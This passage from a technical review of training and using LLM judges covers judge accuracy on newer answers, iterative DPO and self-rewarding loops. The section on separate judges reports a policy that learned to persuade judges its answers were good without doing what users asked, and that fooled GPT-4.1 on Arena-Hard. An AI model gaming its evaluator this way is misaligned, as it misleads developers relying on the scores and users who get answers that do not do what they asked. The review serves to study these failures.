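The compatibility shift is the clearest sign that judges adapt to the answers they train on. Untrained models judged weak answers more accurately than strong ones, but eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers were 1.3 to 3.4 points less accurate on weak answers than on strong ones.

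### Unseen questions

Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on new answers to problems from its training data. Of the 18 judges, 17 were more accurate on these than on answers to unseen problems. Mistral-24B trained with both losses on strong answers had the largest gap, scoring 81.3% on training problems and 71.1% on unseen ones.

The untrained Mistral-24B scored 37.7% on the first set and 38.0% on the second, so the unseen problems were no harder. The trained judge had probably memorised some of the answers. A new solution to a familiar problem has the same correct result, so a judge that remembers the result can skip checking the reasoning. Judges trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, lost 2.8 to 10.2 points on unseen problems. Judges trained with SFT alone lost at most 4.7 points, and one gained slightly.

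Most of what the judges learned carried over, since 71.1% is far above 38.0%. But a developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data could overestimate its accuracy by up to ten points, even if all the answers are new.

### Beyond mathematics

The 2025 preprint by Singh and colleagues covered only mathematics. The published version adds MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 areas, including law and psychology, and tests judges based on the two Mistral models. The effects were in the same direction as in mathematics but smaller. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy on strong ones. Retraining gained 1.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, 2.3 to 3.0 with DPO and 3.2 to 4.4 with both. The loss on unseen questions was 1.1 to 4.5 points.

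Singh and colleagues suggest that judges lose accuracy on newer answers more slowly when questions test knowledge than when they require difficult reasoning. But the MMLU-Pro judges also had only 10,000 training examples and never exceeded 58% accuracy on unseen questions, so they may have had less accuracy to lose.

Both datasets have answers that a program can check, so they don't show how judges' accuracy changes over time on essays, advice or conversation, where new models may differ more in style than in correctness and people's preferences can also change. The two answers in every pair came from the same model, whereas developers who rank models compare answers from different ones. The experiment also left out questions that a model got right in all or none of 20 attempts, which removed between 35% and 64% of the mathematics problems, depending on the model. It did not include ratings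 of single answers or judges trained with reinforcement learning.

### Updating an existing judge

Instead of training a new judge, developers can continue training the old one on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, giving the judges trained on weak answers one further pass through the strong ones. The table shows consistent accuracy on unseen problems, with weak answers before the slash and strong answers after it:

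| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answers only | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Weak, then strong, β = 1 | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |
| Weak, then strong, β = 0.1 | 40.1 / 38.4 | 54.7 / 53.1 | 64.5 / 62.4 |
| Strong answers only | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

With β = 1, the updated judges were still about four points worse on strong answers than judges trained only on those answers, and two of the three updated judges had barely improved. These scores are evidence against Singh and colleagues' conclusion that continual training removes most of the benefit of training a new judge. The comparison somewhat favors the new judges, because they made three passes through the strong answers.

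As in any DPO training, a low β lets the judge move further from its starting point, so the judge should become more specialised and keep less of its earlier behaviour.

Results from SFR-Judge-8B fit this expectation. Wang and colleagues adapted it to grade answers that must rely on supplied documents, such as summaries. They used 12,500 comparisons from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers marked for unsupported claims, and tried five values of β from 0.01 to 0.7. The lowest value gave the best result, 55.6%, on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests this kind of grading. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 55.3% as a prompted judge. Plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 45.2% after the same training.

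The ten-point difference suggests that broad training in judging makes later specialisation easier. But SFR-Judge's original data included RAGTruth in another format, so some of the advantage may come from earlier training on the same material. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of general accuracy at β = 0.01 as minimal, but they plot it without giving a number.

A low β did not work as well in the shelf-life experiment. At β = 0.1, the updated Ministral and Mistral-24B judges became worse on unseen problems with both kinds of answers, but improved by 4.9 and 1.6 points on strong answers to problems from the training data. The weaker restraint seems to have let them memorise more, since the update reused the same problems. Updating on new answers to new questions might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

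### Are trained judges just classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, broader criticism in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They argued that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which fits its training data but no longer follows new grading instructions. They tested four judges trained with SFT, so their evidence does not concern DPO.

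The judges did well on their own tests but often failed on each other's. Prometheus, trained to rate single answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference ratings on its own test, against 0.74 for GPT-4. When asked to choose between two answers from another judge's test, it was right 24.6% of the time. Having it rate each answer separately and then comparing the ratings raised its accuracy to 54.2%. JudgeLM and PandaLM, trained to compare answers, kept to their usual output format even when prompted to explain their reasoning first.

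Huang and colleagues then trained three models on the same data: a 7B model that wrote its verdicts, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, their accuracy was 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The three also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. These results show that the task did not require a large model, but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning destroys general ability, because models that learn the same labels well will agree with each other. The failures with new formats and instructions are stronger evidence of that loss.

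Those failures seem to come from narrow training data rather than from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge on three grading formats with varied criteria and found that its accuracy changed little with prompts it had not seen in training. On their classification tests, the 8B SFR-Judge averaged 85.4%, while Auto-J, one of the four judges in the earlier study, averaged 43.9%.

DPO is not necessary for this breadth either. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained their FARE judges by SFT on 2.5 million examples of five grading tasks. FARE-20B improved on gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from, at choosing between answers (from 59.4% to 64.3% on JudgeBench) and at finding wrong steps in mathematics (from 73.9 to 84.4 on ProcessBench). Training on another 15,000 code comparisons raised its accuracy at judging software tests by about ten points.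 The team also drew many of the training answers from 12 models in six families, citing the shelf-life study. This is a sensible precaution against losing accuracy on newer answers, although the main results do not isolate its effect.

Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge cannot generally replace the best prompted one, and that conclusion has held up better than their explanation for it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 84.9% on JudgeBench, about 20 points more than FARE-20B, though both FARE judges beat GPT-5 at grading how models use software tools.

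Developers can send cases unfamiliar to the trained judge to a stronger one. Huang and colleagues measured how spread out the trained judge's token probabilities were, subtracted the same measure for its starting model, and used the result to pick the half of the cases where the judge was less confident. They sent that half to GPT-4. The average score on four tests rose from 69.7 with JudgeLM alone to 77.5, close to GPT-4's 78.9. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3, so roughly three points of the gain came from the confidence measure.

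## When a judge's verdicts train other models or itself

When a judge's verdicts become training data, the graded model learns the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. A few rounds of this training can improve a model considerably, but the gains often stop after two or three, and some models get much worse.

### How an error becomes a training target

The usual loop is iterative DPO. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst answers. The updated model then starts the next round.

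Suppose the model answers the question about the train journey four times. Three long answers that show their steps get between 4.1 and 4.3 points out of 5, and a short, correct answer gets 4.0. If the top answer contains an arithmetic mistake, the wrong answer becomes the preferred output and the correct one the rejected output. DPO uses only the order, so a lead of 0.3 points counts as much as a lead of 3. When answers are otherwise close in quality, a judge's slight preference for long answers can decide which answer is preferred in most pairs.

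*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a judge with the opposite preference, for shorter answers. The researchers used DPO on the judge's verdicts to make a model's writing more colloquial. In 68% of the pairs on which the verdicts agreed, the judge had chosen the shorter answer. After the second training run, the model's answers were less than a third as long as before training. Using only pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem, because colloquial answers also tend to be brief. An SFT term with a weight of 0.3 restored the length but removed the colloquial style, while a weight of 0.1 preserved both.

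### One model in both roles

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgements. A model had written the judgements, and the team kept those whose scores matched human rankings.

A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each and rated every answer three times, and the team averaged the ratings. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair, unless they were tied. The team ran two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs:

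| | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But their test set had only 541 examples, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance. The original human-ranked examples raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

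The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rate is based on GPT-4 verdicts that were not adjusted for length. Members of the team also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, so the gain is less likely to reflect only GPT-4's biases, although people can favour long answers too.

The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expect the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge solutions step by step.

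*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared sources of rankings for DPO on GSM8K. DPO raised accuracy by 7.7 points when a strong judge ranked the solutions, but by only 1.5 points when the model ranked its own. Random rankings lowered it by 0.1 points. The model's rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the strong judge's, so they were slightly misleading overall. Using the model's own rankings, a method that learned from the whole ranking did worse than DPO, reducing accuracy to 55.4%, about 12 points below the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B, which already solved most of the problems, self-ranking did almost as well as ranking by Qwen3-30B (84.1% against 84.4%).

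### Training the judging role as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first learned to judge from Yuan's human-ranked examples. In each of four rounds, it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times.

To train the judging role, the team took, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The team converted the results into Elo scores and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring judgements. This method uses the model's own comparisons to determine which judgement is better, whereas Con-J's training uses a human label to determine which verdict is right.

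The team also controlled the length of answers with a setting called ρ. It treats all answers with scores close to the highest as equally good and makes the shortest of them the preferred output. Similarly, the longest answer with a score close to the lowest becomes the rejected output. "Close" means within a fraction ρ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In this invented example, ρ is 0.4, the value in the last round:

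| Answer | Score | Characters | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,400 | Preferred | – |
| B | 4.6 | 1,500 | – | Preferred |
| C | 3.7 | 2,600 | – | Rejected |
| D | 3.2 | 1,200 | Rejected | – |

Length control makes the preferred answer shorter than the rejected one, instead of twice as long. The model's answers to test prompts stayed at about 2,000 characters over the four rounds.

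The baseline was self-rewarding with length control but no training for the judging role. The table gives the judge's agreement with human rankings and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in percent:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement, baseline | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
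| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Win rate, baseline | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

The answers kept improving by GPT-4's standards, but after four rounds the judge agreed with people no more than at the start. The human rankings cover only 190 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be chance. Agreement probably did peak in round 2 before falling back.

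The meta-judge became biased towards the judgement with the higher score, preferring it 63.0% of the time in round 1 and 97.7% in round 2. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also became more biased towards the judgement shown first. The team trained the judging role only in the first two rounds.

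The final four-point lead in win rate may not come entirely from the meta-judge. The team chose ρ and the saved version of the model separately for each method and round, and did not use ρ to control the baseline's answer length until round 4. An outside grader was not necessarily better. When the explicit reward model Starling-RM-34B chose the answer pairs in round 1, the win rate was only 24.6%, perhaps because Starling favours long answers.

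### When self-rewarding converges

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding converges under certain conditions. Their proof simplifies the reward for an answer to the log-probability that the model already gives that answer, so the model writes no verdicts.

The formula for the best policy in RLHF shows the effect of this reward. With β = 1, each round squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three answers that start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. The most probable answer becomes more probable, whether or not it is right.

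Convergence in the theorem means this kind of certainty. A prompt counts as a failure if the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of failures is, with high probability, at most of the order of:

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer. The constant c is the lowest probability of a favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that c and γ are above 0, that the model can represent the best policy, and that β is at most on the order of 1/√n.

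Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the value in brackets is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. So extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure of its answers, c is small and the bound stays weak.

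*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) illustrates how a model can be certain without being correct. In its experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct when its sampled answers to a multiple-choice question agreed with each other. Across 64 questions, the model mostly settled on the same letter.

### How many errors the loop tolerates

A written verdict can draw on more than the probability of an answer, so self-judging can correct a model as well as make it more certain. Whether it does depends on how often the verdicts are right. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers to safety-related questions for three rounds. They used GPT-5's verdicts as the reference and flipped some of Llama's correct verdicts:

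| Correct verdicts flipped | Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 |

In this experiment, flipping one correct verdict in 20 removed nearly all of the benefit, and flipping one in ten made training harmful.

Most of the later damage came from changes in the judge. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same first update but a frozen copy of the judge. With 15% of correct verdicts flipped, answer quality fell another 12.8 points after that update when the model kept judging itself, but only 0.1 points when the frozen copy judged. The model uses the same parameters to answer and to judge, so training on wrong verdicts about answers can also make its next verdicts worse.

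This can happen without any flipped verdicts. Over three ordinary rounds, answer quality improved in three stronger models, with Qwen-2.5-7B rising from 86.6% to 90.1%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. Restricting updates that would change its verdicts left its answer quality at 84.4%, still lower than before training. The level of agreement needed varied between models, so 80% is not a general threshold.

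Other loops also have a limited number of useful rounds. DICE, which labels pairs with implicit rewards, lost most of its gains in the third round. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of standard iterative DPO fell from 28.7% after two rounds to 23.4% after three. Merging earlier versions of the model to form the reference model raised the third-round win rate to 38.8%, so the decline depends partly on how developers run the loop.

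### Verdicts from a separate judge

A separate judge stays fixed while the policy changes. Wang and colleagues used their DPO-trained SFR-Judge-70B to rate answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a five-point scale, then trained Llama with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.5%, compared with 40.5% when the reward model ArmoRM chose the pairs and 39.3% when PairRM did. Llama's win rate before such training was about 23% in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, so all three graders helped.

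In a second test, SFR-Judge used its own critiques to rewrite the low-rated answers, and each rewrite was paired with the original as the preferred output. This raised the win rate to 44.3%, but an untuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached 43.6% in the same role, so DPO training of the judge added little to the rewriting. Wang and colleagues took the ArmoRM and PairRM results from another paper and did not report answer lengths, so small differences between the graders are weak evidence.

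A frozen judge can still fail if the policy learns to write answers that the judge overrates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* examined this risk with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. gpt-oss-120b labelled the data for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges gave only a score, while others had learned to reason first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The judges then scored answers from three policies during GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained policies. Neither the judges nor the policies were trained with DPO in this experiment.

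Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but these scores were misleading. When the researchers read one policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to persuade judges that its answers were good without doing what the user had asked. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

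The judges' accuracy on a fixed test did not predict these outcomes. A 14B judge that did not reason agreed more closely with the gold standard (87.8, where 100 is perfect) than a 4B judge that did reason (85.9). Yet policies trained with the 14B judge ended with low gold-standard scores, while those trained with the 4B judge ended with high ones.

A policy probably has less opportunity to find such weaknesses in a few rounds of DPO, because each round trains it on a limited set of answers. In the GRPO experiment, gold-standard scores began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But none of these studies ran DPO and GRPO against the same judge for long enough to compare the risk.

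### Checks during training

Early stopping limits the damage if the evaluator is not the judge that supplies the training data. Yuan and colleagues saved their model every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare its answers with those from the previous save. Claude 2 did not help write the training labels, and GPT-4 did the final evaluation. But a second judge can share the first one's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did in the reasoning-judge experiment. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stops improving or gets worse.

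Held-out human labels are a more independent check, but they need to cover the answers that the model currently writes. In the Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding experiments, people ranked answers written by other people. The Meta-Rewarding paper suggests that its judge's agreement with these rankings fell in later rounds because the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones. A judge could also remain accurate on the old answers while getting worse at judging new ones, and the fixed rankings would not reveal it.

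Developers can check the labels on training pairs in every round. *J-Zero* (2026) did this for a loop in which one role sets tasks, another solves them and a third judges. An independent evaluator compared the two answers in each pair. For one type of pair, it agreed with the label more than 60% of the time in every round. For another type, in which answers built from subtasks were labelled as better, it agreed only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time in each of the first three. Most of those early labels favoured the worse answer, so a developer could have left out this type of pair until its labels became reliable.

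When the correct answer is known, a program can check every reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for all 25,600 answers in each reinforcement learning run. Its judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the rate of correct answers throughout, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, and in the reasoning-judge experiment scores didn't rise quickly until step 700 or later.
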